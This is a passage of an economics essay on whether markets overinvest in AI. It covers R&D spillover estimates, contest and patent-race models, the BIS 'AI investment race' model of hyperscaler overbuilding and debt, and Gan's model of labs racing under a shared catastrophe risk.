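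In *AgentRxiv* (2025), three automated laboratories running in parallel reached higher accuracy sooner than a single one, but cost about $280 in total instead of $92. Some of the extra money paid for parallel experiments on similar ideas. Neither experiment measures λ for the industry, but both suggest that replacing human researchers with AI won't end duplication. Rival companies also have much less opportunity to coordinate than agents that share a notebook.

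### Steady growth and small firms

The formulas apply only to an economy in which research, designs and output all grow at constant rates. This requires φ + λσ/α to be less than 1. Otherwise each round of discoveries speeds up the next and growth keeps accelerating. The formulas can't describe that acceleration, which many people want a model of AI to capture, or a sudden build-out in which spending multiplies within a few years.

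Even in the steady case, the planner's economy and the market's settle at the same long-run growth rate, though the planner's has more designs and higher output at every date. In this model, a market that does too little research reaches a given level of technology later than the planner would.

The model also has no risk of catastrophe, and research harms only the owners of the designs it replaces. Including a catastrophe can reverse the gap between market and planner investment, as the shared harm from AI capacity does in Pinter's model of misaligned AI.

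Finally, no firm in the model can win lasting control of the market. Research firms are small and expect to break even. Jones and Williams count patent races as a source of duplication, but λ stays the same however much the winner stands to gain. If a few companies believe that one of them will dominate a very large market, they may duplicate far more of each other's research than this λ allows for.

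Jones and Williams also left out some forces that lead markets to do too little research, such as imitation and the difficulty of raising money for research that outsiders can't judge. They believe these omissions bias their results toward finding overinvestment. That is reasonable for ordinary research, and imitation matters for AI too, but the effects of the omitted prize and catastrophe may be much larger.

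### Estimates from data

Economists can also measure the social return to research without describing the market. *Measuring the Social Return to R&D* (Jones and Williams 1998) does this with a thought experiment. Society moves one unit of output from consumption to research this year. Next year it uses the new knowledge and cuts research by just enough to bring the stock of knowledge back to its old path. The extra consumption next year is the social return.

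The planner keeps adding research until this return has fallen to the interest rate. In the 1997 draft by Jones and Williams, that condition leads to

optimal share ÷ actual share = measured return / [r − (1 − λ) g_Y]

where the measured return comes from studies that compare productivity growth across industries with different research spending. Using 30 percent, toward the low end of those studies, and an interest rate of 7 percent, optimal research is at least four times actual research. The published version gives a range of at least two to four times.

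Duplication does not weaken this conclusion, because measured productivity growth is already net of duplicated work. The conclusion's main weakness is that the measured return may overstate how productive research is, since industries with good opportunities may both do more research and grow faster.

Measuring the private return as well requires separating spillovers from business stealing. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) measure how closely firms' patent fields match, since firms in the same fields can learn from one another, and how closely their product markets match, since firms selling the same products compete for customers. Many pairs of firms are close in only one of these respects, which allows the two effects to be separated. They find that spillovers are much stronger than business stealing and that the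 social return is at least twice the private return.

Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeat the exercise with 1,985 US firms and data up to 2015. Their calculation is short enough to show:

social return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7%

private return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.5 × 0.086) = 13.6%

The first number, 2.345, is the median firm's output divided by its accumulated research. A firm's output rises by 0.015 percent when its own accumulated research rises by 1 percent, and by 0.231 percent when the research of technologically similar firms rises by 1 percent. When its product rivals do 1 percent more research, the firm's market value falls by 0.086 percent, and Lucking and colleagues assume that half of this fall is lost output.

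The social return is about four times the private return, and about three-quarters of the private return comes from taking output from rivals. In the older sample, which ended in 2001, the social return was 55.0 percent and the private return was 20.7 percent. Both returns were about as high in 2015 as in 1985, though spillovers rose temporarily during the dot-com boom. The calculation treats all firms as equally large and equally connected, which is a poor description of the AI industry.

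Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, estimate the social return to research without tracing spillovers. (This is Benjamin Jones, not the Charles Jones of Jones and Williams.) They imagine that the United States stops all innovation for one year. It saves that year's research spending, about 2.7 percent of output, but reaches every later level of productivity a year late, which leaves it 1.8 percent poorer in each future year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the permanent loss is worth 1.8/5, or 36 percent of a year's output. Dividing 36 by 2.7 gives a return of about $13 per dollar of research.

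This figure already accounts for business stealing, which is reflected in national output, and for duplicated and failed projects, which are included in total spending. It may be too high because some productivity growth comes from sources other than formal research, and because new ideas take time to spread and often need new equipment. It may also be too low because output statistics miss many gains in health and product quality, as well as benefits to other countries.

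The $13 is also an average, while a decision to expand research depends on what the next dollar adds. If λ is 0.5, the next dollar adds half as much as the average one, or $6.50, which would still make it a very good investment.

Fieldhouse and Mertens, in *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, find large social returns to federal nondefense research, broadly in line with estimates for private and total R&D. Given all this evidence, it is reasonable to start by assuming that an ordinary industry does too little research, but none of the evidence comes from AI labs, and most of it predates them.

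### When the gap changes sign

The earlier estimates treat output that an innovator takes from a rival as a transfer, with no effect on society's total output. In *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation*, Okumura (2026) argues that this is wrong when companies charge different markups. Suppose a worker costs any company $100. A small company sells what the worker makes for $110, and a dominant rival sells it for $150. If the small company cuts its costs, expands and hires the worker away from the rival, society loses $40 of output. The small company ignores this loss because it doesn't reduce the company's own profit.

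Okumura measures such effects for US public companies in 2015. Companies with less than 5 percent of their market do 40 percent of the R&D. Without spillovers, more than 90 percent of that research would return less to society than it costs. When Okumura adds the spillovers that Bloom and colleagues estimated, 99.7 percent of the research by the companies that generate them is worth its cost, and the social return averages 6.24 times the private return. The case for more research by small companies therefore depends entirely on spillovers. A company with an above-average markup can have the opposite effect on its market, because the workers it attracts may produce more value there.

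The method of Bloom and colleagues, applied to the same data, gives a ratio of only 2.62, mostly because it estimates a higher private return. It counts the full value of the output that rivals lose as the innovator's gain, without subtracting the cost of the labor and materials needed to make that output. This affects the three-quarters of the private return that Lucking and colleagues attribute to rivalry. If Okumura is right, companies gain less from business stealing than the older estimates imply, and the gap between private and social returns is wider.

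The market can also do the wrong kind of research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that combine existing ideas with the help of AI. Combining ideas from distant fields fails more often but produces larger advances. AI makes distant combinations easier to find, which at first encourages firms to try them. But AI also helps their competitors, so each successful firm can expect to lose its monopoly sooner. When AI does enough of the research, this second effect can outweigh the first, and firms go back to small, safe improvements.

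If each innovation adds less to knowledge than a certain threshold, a planner would choose more distant combinations than the market does. More money alone would not close this gap, because firms would spend it on the same small improvements.

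## The BIS model: firms racing for a few dominant positions

In Jones and Williams's model, no firm can win lasting control of a market. If AI companies expect a few of them to dominate, each has a further reason to spend, because even spending that adds little to the technology may improve its chance of being one of those few. Economists model this motive as a contest, in which rivals spend to raise their chance of winning a prize and losers do not get their money back.

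### A contest for a fixed prize

Suppose N equal firms compete for a prize V. Firm i spends xᵢ, all the firms together spend X, and the firm's chance of winning is its share of the total, xᵢ/X. Its expected profit is

V xᵢ/X − xᵢ

The firm keeps spending until another dollar raises its expected winnings by exactly a dollar:

V (X − xᵢ)/X² = 1

Equal firms all spend the same amount x, so X = Nx. Substituting this gives

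x = (N − 1)V/N²

If five firms compete for a $100 billion prize, each spends $16 billion, for a total of $80 billion. Each has a one-in-five chance of winning, which is worth $20 billion, so its expected profit is $4 billion. With N firms and a prize of V, total spending is (N − 1)V/N, which rises from half the prize with two firms to nine-tenths with ten.

At this point another $1 billion would raise a firm's chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is worth about $1 billion to it. That gain would be entirely business stealing, since each of the four rivals would lose a quarter of a point, or $250 million. The industry would have spent $1 billion and gained nothing. A planner who cares about total welfare, or only about the industry's joint profit, would give the prize to any one of the firms and spend almost nothing.

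### When spending enlarges the prize

AI spending also builds data centers that people use. Suppose the prize is now the industry's revenue R(X), which grows with total spending, and each firm's share of it is still xᵢ/X. With equal firms, the condition for the last dollar becomes

(1/N) R′(X) + ((N − 1)/N) R(X)/X = 1

R′(X) is the revenue that one more dollar of capacity adds for the industry, and R(X)/X is the average revenue per dollar. With five firms, the average gets four-fifths of the weight. When extra capacity pushes prices down, the average exceeds R′(X), so firms build more capacity than would maximize their joint profit, which peaks where R′(X) = 1.

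How far past depends on the price elasticity of demand, E, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If E is constant and above 1, and customers use all the capacity, the two comparisons are

firms ÷ joint-profit benchmark = [(1 − 1/(NE)) / (1 − 1/E)]^E

firms ÷ welfare planner = [1 − 1/(NE)]^E

The welfare planner keeps building until users value the next unit of capacity at exactly its cost. With five firms, the formulas give:

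| Elasticity of demand | Spending ÷ joint-profit benchmark | Spending ÷ welfare planner's level |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 0.81 |
| 1.5 | 4.2 | 0.81 |

Firms spend several times more than would be best for the industry as a whole, but about a fifth less than would be best for society. A cartel would build less and charge more. Competition lowers prices, which helps customers more than it hurts the firms.

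This shortfall can turn into overinvestment if a dominant AI company also takes over profits that other businesses already earn, for instance from search advertising or office software. At an elasticity of 2, the five firms invest more than the welfare planner would once these captured profits exceed one-eighth of the planner's investment. If the planner would invest $2 trillion, $250 billion of captured profits would cancel the shortfall, and anything more would lead to overinvestment.

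### Patent races

Neither version includes time. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, models a race in which each firm pays for a research program at the start. A bigger program has a higher chance of success each year, and the first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. If h(xᵢ) is firm i's yearly chance, H the sum of all the firms' chances and r the interest rate, the firm's expected profit is

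V h(xᵢ)/(r + H) − xᵢ

When more rivals enter, each firm spends less because it is less likely to win. But there are more programs, so the invention is expected sooner. The following example assumes a prize of $100 billion and an interest rate of 5 percent. A $1 billion program has a 2 percent chance of success each year, and doubling that chance costs four times as much.

| Firms | Spending per firm | Total spending | Expected wait |
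|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12.2 billion | $12 billion | 14.3 years |
| 2 | $11.6 billion | $23 billion | 7.3 years |
| 5 | $7.0 billion | $35 billion | 3.8 years |
| 10 | $4.1 billion | $41 billion | 2.5 years |

If the five firms maximized their joint profit, they would spend a total of only $9.7 billion and expect to wait about 7.2 years. Loury concludes that a given number of rivals spends too much, assuming that the winner collects the invention's full social value. The conclusion changes if the winner collects only part of that value. In this example, the five rivals move at the best speed for society if the invention is worth about $520 billion to society and the winner keeps 19 percent of that. If the invention is worth more, they move too slowly.

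How a firm responds to new rivals also depends on when it pays for research. Lee and Wilde (1980) changed Loury's model so that firms pay year by year and stop when one of them wins. Each firm then spends more when rivals enter, instead of less. AI companies pay for some things in advance, such as data centers, and for others as they go, such as researchers.

In *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (1980), Dasgupta and Stiglitz also find that rivalry can make research faster than is socially best. Their *Industrial Structure and the Nature of Innovative Activity*, from the same year, shows that an industry can overspend on research and still have worse technology, because its firms repeat the same early steps. Firms in this model do research to cut their own production costs, and new firms enter until profits disappear. Suppose the elasticity of demand is 0.5 and doubling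 a firm's research lowers its unit cost by 13 percent. By their formulas, twelve firms enter and together spend 15 percent more on research than a welfare planner would. But each spends less than a tenth of what the planner would spend on a single laboratory, so their production costs end up 60 percent above the planner's.

Naudé, Gries and Dimitri model an AI arms race as an innovation contest with winner-takes-all effects, which encourage investment but may produce a less safe system. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms raises their total speed, as adding rivals does in Loury's race. But in this model, the firms gain speed by taking resources from safety work.

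### The BIS model, step by step

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), in Basel, serves the world's central banks. One of its economists, Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, published *The AI investment race* in July 2026. Its model combines a contest between firms, borrowing, and a technology whose payoff the firms don't yet know. Two weeks earlier, the BIS had used the model in its *Annual Economic Report 2026* to assess the AI boom.

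The main firms are hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centers. They have financial ties to AI labs and chip makers, and they compete for the few dominant positions that bring in most of the market's revenue.

Firms compete somewhat less intensely when there are several positions to win instead of one. Rungcharoenkitkul cites work by Clark and Riis (1996) on contests with more than one winner, in which spending that fails to win the first prize still counts toward the next. If the $100 billion prize is split into two prizes of $50 billion and no firm can win both, the five firms' total spending falls from $80 billion to $67.5 billion, which is still about two-thirds of the combined prizes.

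Firms in the BIS model can gain a head start by investing early, and a firm that waits alone may lose its place, so they commit money before they know how productive AI will be. A planner would give more weight to waiting, because data centers are hard to put to other uses if AI proves less productive than expected. BIS economists add that shortages of electricity and advanced chips may make the race worse, because firms try to secure future capacity with long contracts.

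Debt and circular financing allow firms to commit more than their own cash flow would cover. In a typical circular arrangement, a hyperscaler or chip maker buys a stake in an AI lab, and the lab promises to buy computing power or chips from it for several years. Suppose a hyperscaler pays $10 billion for its stake and the lab orders $10 billion of computing. The hyperscaler has a customer for its new data centers, but it supplied the customer's money. If the lab fails, the hyperscaler loses both the value of its stake and the order.

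Rungcharoenkitkul calibrates the model with company accounts and disclosed deals. BIS economists say evidence from earlier technology booms also informed the calibration. The deal data are the weaker part because the deals carry very different legal weight. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) separates signed or filed contracts from announcements, letters of intent and analysts' totals. It classifies OpenAI's $300 billion computing agreement with Oracle as a reported contract with undisclosed terms. A company can drop a letter of intent much more easily than a contract, so a calibration that treats both as firm commitments would overstate how tightly the companies are tied together.

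### One and a half times the efficient level, or three

In the conservative baseline of *The AI investment race*, firms invest about 1.5 times the socially efficient amount. When demand is less elastic, they invest around three times the efficient amount.

Elasticity matters so much because it determines how extra capacity affects revenue. When demand is elastic, a fall in the price of AI brings in many new customers and uses, so the industry's revenue keeps growing as it builds. When demand is less elastic, the same capacity mostly lowers prices. Building then adds little to the industry's revenue, but it can still win a firm its rivals' customers. The efficient level of investment falls by more than the firms' spending does, and the ratio of spending to the efficient level rises. The simple five-firm model behaves the same way when the benchmark is joint profit.

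Which estimate applies to AI depends partly on the period. Electricity had many uses beyond lighting, but people took decades to find most of them. Demand for AI could likewise be very elastic in the long run but much less so over the few years before today's chips wear out. So the higher estimate may be the better guide to a sudden build-out, even if many people eventually buy cheap AI.

Firms in a contest can overbuild even if none of them misjudges the technology. Each may know that the industry as a whole is building too much and still be worse off if it alone cuts back. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) calls hyperscalers' spending partly defensive for this reason. A company that doesn't invest risks losing business customers and partnerships with labs, but the capacity it builds to keep them may not earn enough to cover its cost.

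### Why larger booms end in deeper busts

Firms spend the money before they learn how productive AI is. Suppose, using made-up revenue figures, that a sector that invests $2 trillion earns $3 trillion if AI works as hoped, and a sector that invests $4 trillion earns $4.2 trillion. The larger boom leaves a surplus of only $0.2 trillion, compared with $1 trillion for the smaller one. If AI turns out half as productive, revenue halves in both cases, so the smaller boom loses $0.5 trillion and the larger one loses $1.9 trillion.

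BIS economists use the calibrated model to make a similar comparison for total commitments of roughly $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion between 2025 and 2030. In their bad scenario, productivity falls by 50 percent and some of the financing arrangements fail. The sector's net surplus shrinks as committed investment rises, and it can become negative in adverse scenarios.

Debt then adds to the losses. AI hardware is specialized, so the natural buyers for a failing company's chips are other AI companies, which are likely to be short of money at the same time. If a company owns $100 billion of hardware and owes $60 billion, a 30 percent fall in the resale price cuts the owners' stake from $40 billion to $10 billion. That is a 75 percent loss, compared with 30 percent for a company without debt. Lenders may force the indebted company to sell, which lowers the value of similar chips that other companies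 own. Companies don't take this effect into account when they borrow.

The race to commit early makes a bust more likely as well as more costly, because the boom can continue only if AI proves very productive. In Rungcharoenkitkul's network analysis, trouble at one firm can also spread to others through stakes, loans and purchase commitments, especially when a few firms are at the center of the network. BIS economists warn that companies disclose these deals poorly and may pledge the same asset to several lenders.

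A boom could end even if the technology doesn't disappoint. TechNode Global reports that Chia Der Jiun, head of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, said the race may slow if one firm wins or if investors lose confidence and demand higher returns. Lenders to the losing firms would be badly hurt by a clear win, even though it would be a good sign for AI.

BIS economists compare the AI boom with the canal and railway manias, the 1920s and the dot-com boom, which all began with a real breakthrough and ended in recession. Four selected episodes can't show how often such booms end badly. Canals and railways also differ from AI hardware because they served people long after their investors had lost money. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its capacity a year, as *GATE* assumes, only about a third is left after three years, though the buildings and power connections last longer.

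### Whose gains the efficient level counts

The BIS annual report applies the model from *The AI investment race* and defines net economic surplus as revenue minus capital spending and debt service. This is close to the joint-profit benchmark. Rungcharoenkitkul, however, describes the paper's benchmark as socially efficient and compares firms' investment with "the social returns from the technology", which sounds like a welfare planner's standard. The report's measure includes what users pay for AI but omits what AI is worth to them beyond the price, as well as any benefit to later researchers. Debt service is also partly income for lenders, so a planner would subtract it only to the extent that it reflects the real cost of tying up capital.

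Using a welfare planner as the benchmark instead of joint profit could reverse the finding of overinvestment. In the simple model, this change multiplies the efficient investment by four when the elasticity is 2, and by about five when it is 1.5. By the planner's standard, firms that invest 1.5 or even 3 times the joint-profit level are investing too little. These multiples don't carry over directly to the BIS model, which has features the simple one lacks, including uncertainty and fire sales. But they are large enough that we can't infer much about welfare from the estimate of 1.5 times unless the benchmark includes users.

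Suppose it does include them in full. Spillovers to later researchers could still matter, and they need not be large. At an elasticity of 2, efficient investment grows with the square of the social value of each unit of capacity. If spillovers raise that value by about 22 percent, the efficient level rises by half and the overinvestment in the baseline disappears. To cancel a threefold overinvestment at an elasticity of 1.5, spillovers would have to more than double the social value of capacity.

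Whether spillovers of 22 percent are plausible depends on what firms spend the money on. The studies that find large spillovers are about R&D, but most spending in the BIS model is on capacity, and a rival learns little from another company's buildings or cooling systems. The case for overinvestment is therefore fairly good for data centers that mainly serve customers and weaker for the chips that labs use for research.

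The surplus that BIS economists calculate also leaves out the losses that a bust would cause outside the industry, for example to construction contractors' employees and households whose savings are in technology shares. The June report discusses these losses at length. A planner who included them would want less borrowing and probably less investment. This is true however much users gain from AI, since most of those gains would be available from a slower build-out with less debt.

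### Other readings of the same spending

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, interpret the investment figures differently. They ask what companies must believe about future productivity for their spending to make sense. They conclude that companies must expect a large boom, one that adds 5 to 58 percentage points to cumulative economic growth by 2030. As Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* explains, their model assumes a frictionless economy, and the inference requires assumptions about market power and the chance of a boom.

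A race for dominant positions would make firms' spending a less reliable measure of what they expect from AI. If rivalry makes firms invest 1.5 times what the technology justifies, anyone who infers their expectations from their spending will think they are more optimistic than they are. But we can't tell from high spending alone whether firms are very confident or in fierce competition, since both produce it. Evidence on what companies would spend if their rivals cut back would be more useful, but it is hard to get.

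The premise that a few winners will last is also open to doubt. The OECD brief found that foundation models have been a dynamic market, which suggests that leading positions in it may not last. The prize would then be smaller and the race less intense. According to a commentary in the Stanford Economic Review (2026), the rapid turnover of models is instead a sign of an arms race, in which firms replace one another's products before society has made full use of them.

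BIS economists have varied in how worried they are. In January, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, judged the risks to the economy and financial stability to be moderate, but noted that share prices had run far ahead of debt markets. By June, the BIS annual report warned of a possible "protracted investment bust", though Lichtenberg (2026), in *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*, notes that it does not go so far as to call the boom a bubble.

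In October, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) described in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* how automation can discourage further investment. As automation moves income from workers into more AI investment, the consumer market shrinks, and automating the next task may no longer be profitable. The two papers are compatible, since firms could overbuild in a race for today's market and later stop investing because too few customers remain.

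Rivalry doesn't always speed firms up, either. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, compare competing firms with a benchmark that maximizes their joint profit when deploying AI carries a safety risk. A first-mover advantage can make firms deploy too early. But a firm may hold back to learn from a rival's experience, and if enough firms do so, too few enter. A contest model in which only a head start matters leaves out this reason to wait.

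## AI labs racing under a shared risk of catastrophe

Firms in the BIS model can lose their own money and their lenders'. If faster AI development also raises the chance of a catastrophe that ruins every lab, each lab has a reason to slow down. But a lab that slows down bears the full commercial cost of making every lab safer. Several recent models describe how much faster labs go as a result. In these models, investment mostly means speed, which is how much of its resources a lab puts into making AI more capable, or how long it keeps going. Gan gives the most detailed numbers and uses the joint-profit benchmark.

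### What each lab chooses

Gan's model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each own computing capacity that doubles every six months. Each lab uses 5 percent of its capacity for safety research, chooses a fixed share for capability research, and serves customers with the rest. If the capability research share is 50 percent, the takeoff lasts 18 months. Halving that share lengthens the takeoff to only about 22 months, partly because a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage.

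The danger comes partly from using a capable model, which adds risk every month, and partly from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research lowers both risks, and a year of it cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64 percent. Delay makes the takeoff safer if the extra safety knowledge removes more risk than the extra months of exposure add.

Gan adds up the monthly risks into a cumulative hazard H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). A cumulative hazard of 1.39, for instance, means a 75 percent probability. With N labs, lab n's payoff is

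e^(−(H₁ + … + H_N)/N) × e^(−rTₙ) × (Π pₙ + B)

The first factor is the chance that no lab causes a catastrophe, since a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake. The second discounts the payoff at a monthly rate r until the lab finishes the takeoff at date Tₙ. In the last factor, Π is a commercial prize, pₙ is the lab's chance of winning it, and B is what the company is worth without the prize. Finishing early improves the lab's chances according to

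pₙ = e^(−κTₙ) / (e^(−κT₁) + … + e^(−κT_N))

The parameter κ sets how strongly the market rewards a head start. Gan uses 0.075 per month, so a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one-third if all three are level.

### The hurdle for one more month of delay

V is the amount by which cumulative hazard, H, falls if a lab's takeoff lasts a month longer. Gan calls this the value of a month and expresses it in percent, so 1 percent means that H falls by 0.01. In the main case, V is high when labs move fast and falls as they slow down. A lab keeps slowing down until V no longer exceeds the lab's loss from a month of delay.

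Under a common rule, all the labs delay together. Their relative positions stay the same, so the prize still goes to one of them and the month costs the industry only the discount rate. The rule accepts another month if

V ≥ r

A single lab that delays on its own also loses ground in the contest. If the labs start out level, each month reduces its chance of winning by κ(N − 1)/N². The resulting loss, as a fraction of the lab's expected value, is κ(N − 1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, Π/(Π + NB). The month of delay makes only one of the N labs safer, so industry hazard falls by V/N. The lab accepts the delay if

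V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying by N gives the racing hurdle:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan sets r at 0.25 percent a month and π at one-half, which makes the prize three times as valuable as a single company without it. A month's delay then lowers a lab's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which reduces its expected value by 2.5 percent. Discounting reduces it by another 0.25 percent, for a total loss of 2.75 percent. Because the lab counts only a third of the hazard its delay removes, it will wait only if the month lowers that hazard by at least three times this loss, or about 8.3 percent. Under a common rule, the required reduction is 0.25 percent, about one thirty-third as large.

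Racing labs therefore put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research and finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they put in only 0.06 percent and take 69 months, which lowers the probability to 6 percent. Research can continue at that share because computing power grows almost 3,000-fold over that time. By the end, 0.06 percent is more computing power than the lab's total at the start.

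Most of the reduction in risk requires a long delay. If the common rule is limited to adding 12 months, the best outcome is a 30-month takeoff with a 47 percent probability of catastrophe.

### Why the contest explains 91 percent of the gap, or 39

Racing labs go faster than the common rule because they compete for the prize and because each ignores most of the hazard it creates for the others. Gan removes these two forces one at a time.

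| What labs respond to | Hurdle (% a month) | Research share | Takeoff | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest, and one-third of the hazard | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest, and all the hazard from their own research | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, and one-third of the hazard | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

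(The 37 months come from putting the research share into Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

The probability of catastrophe is 75 percent in the race and 6 percent under the common rule. Ending the contest first lowers it to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If labs first start to count all the hazard from their own research, the probability falls to 33 percent, and ending the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, ending the contest closes 65 percent of the gap.

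The order of the two changes matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard acts as though every private gain from speed, including its gain from the contest, were three times as large. Either change alone therefore removes much of the risk, and whichever comes first accounts for most of the reduction. The order matters less for the date, since ending the contest accounts for about 72 percent of the 51 extra months if it comes first and about 63 percent if it comes second.

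### What Gan put into the model

The 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of companies are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan then assumed that racing labs would put half their computing power into capability research and set κ so that this would be their best choice. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for labs to race this fast, and what a common rule would do in the same circumstances, but not whether real labs are racing this fast.

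No market data support the fitted value of κ, and the results are sensitive to it. If a head start mattered half as much, the same three labs would take 29 months, with a 49 percent probability of catastrophe. If it mattered twice as much, they would put everything except the safety share into research and finish in under 15 months.

The 69-month figure also depends on how quickly safety research makes AI safer. Gan fits this rate to the AI Futures Project's judgment that a regime of outside risk assessments and government limits would cut the probability from 75 to 40 percent. Gan also assumes that this regime is equivalent to a 12-month pause. If labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow development.

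Gan also runs a case with a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed. The racing hurdle falls to 1.7 percent a month, and the common rule lowers the probability to 3.8 percent. By Gan's formula, that takes about 48 months instead of 69. In this case, ending the contest closes 69 percent of the gap if that step is taken first and 20 percent if it is taken second. The calibration breaks down below a full-speed probability of about 12 percent, because labs would put more than half their computing power into research even without a contest. The direction of the gap is therefore fairly robust within the range Gan considers, but the share due to the contest is sensitive to the assumptions.

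The common rule judges investment by joint profit, which leaves out consumers and bystanders and, in this model, even the labs' revenue during the takeoff. Counting consumers could turn overinvestment into underinvestment in the BIS model, but it is much less likely to do so here. A welfare planner would set the hurdle at the fraction of everything at stake that society loses with each month of delay. The race would have the right speed only if each month of delay deprived society of 8.3 percent (a twelfth) of everything a catastrophe would destroy. That is hard to believe if the catastrophe would kill most people or end human control of the future.

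A planner who took consumers into account might still want a faster takeoff than the common rule allows. If society lost 0.75 percent of the total for each month of delay, or about 9 percent a year, the planner would choose the 55-month takeoff in the table and accept a 12 percent probability of catastrophe. In the 25 percent case, the race would be justified if society lost about 20 percent for each year of delay. That rate still seems too high, but the case against the race is weaker.

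### When more labs mean more speed

In Gan's main case, adding labs makes each lab race harder. The last column of the table uses a different assumption about risk. That column and the five-lab hurdle come from putting values into Gan's formulas.

| Labs | Hurdle (% a month) | Research share | Takeoff | Catastrophe probability | Hurdle if each lab adds its own hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 28 months | 53% | 7.5 |
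| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 8.3 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 15 months | 81% | 8.0 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 95% | 15 months | 81% | 7.5 |

Each lab has the same computing power regardless of the number of labs, so a new entrant adds to the industry's total. But the main case also holds the industry's total hazard fixed at any given research share. Five labs are therefore exactly as dangerous together as two with the same research share, and each accounts for a fifth of the danger instead of half. This assumption makes each lab more reckless as the number of labs grows.

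If each new lab instead brings its own danger, which seems more natural for labs that train separate models, the hurdle peaks at three labs and then falls. With two to five labs, the takeoff lasts between 18 and about 20 months. Total risk still rises with the number of labs in the cases Gan calculates, because each added lab could cause a catastrophe. The model therefore gives fairly good reason to think that adding labs increases the danger, but only weak reason to think that it makes the takeoff much faster.

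Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches the opposite conclusion about recklessness. Each developer chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. Whether this happens depends only on the least restricted technology, so a developer that is more cautious than its rivals gives up its chance of winning without making anyone safer. In any equilibrium without randomization, all developers choose the same level of restriction, and the developer that values winning most determines which levels are possible.

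Under Polborn's formula, developers are most reckless when there are two of them, as long as the winner would gain less from the prize than it would lose in a catastrophe. A developer that loosens its restrictions beyond the common level causes all the additional risk, so it has no more reason to ignore that risk in a larger industry. With more rivals, a small advantage is also less likely to decide who wins. A single developer would be safer than either two or ten. If a small technical lead is nearly certain to decide the contest, developers drop all restrictions, even for a prize that is tiny compared with the catastrophe.

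### If every lab published its findings

Gan also considers what would happen if every lab published its capability research immediately. All labs would then work from the same frontier and arrive together, so speed would no longer help a lab win the prize. Each lab's research would also move the whole industry toward danger, so a lab deciding whether to do more would weigh the full hazard against the full benefit of arriving sooner. The hurdle would fall to r, and the labs would choose the same 69-month takeoff as under the common rule.

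Free copying, which leads to too little research in an ordinary industry, removes excess research here. But the model ignores the revenue labs give up when they move chips from customers to capability research, so that research costs them nothing. If it had a cost, each lab would pay for its own research and share the benefit with all the others. Publication could then make development even slower than it would be if the labs maximized their joint profit.

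In practice, publication would have a smaller effect than in the ideal case. A lab that delays publication keeps a head start during the delay, and research it never publishes gives it a private reason to speed up. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who can use the published findings. Choi and colleagues find that a race to deploy AI too early is more likely when firms' technologies are more closely correlated. Publication could add to this risk, because labs that build on the same published methods may well become more alike.

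### What one careful lab achieves

If one of Gan's three labs adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06 percent and the other two remain free to choose their own, those two lower their shares only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about 27 percent of the reduction that the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs.

The other two labs slow down because the careful lab has almost no chance of winning. Each of them now has nearly even odds of the prize and slightly less to gain from a further lead, so the hurdle drops to about 7.5 percent. When N labs are nearly level, rivals respond to one lab's small cut by slowing down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what a company is worth without it. Three labs with a prize three times that value are exactly at the boundary, so the other two would not respond. With five labs, the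 prize would have to be more than 15 times that value, and below that the others would speed up.

More safety research doesn't end the race either. If every lab had to put 25 percent of its computing power into safety, racing labs would put all the rest into capability research. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent, compared with 4 percent under a common rule with the same safety share. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord doesn't limit speed, so in the model it can reduce risk but won't slow the labs. The model can't be used to assess how well the audits would work.

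### Dividing fixed resources between speed and safety

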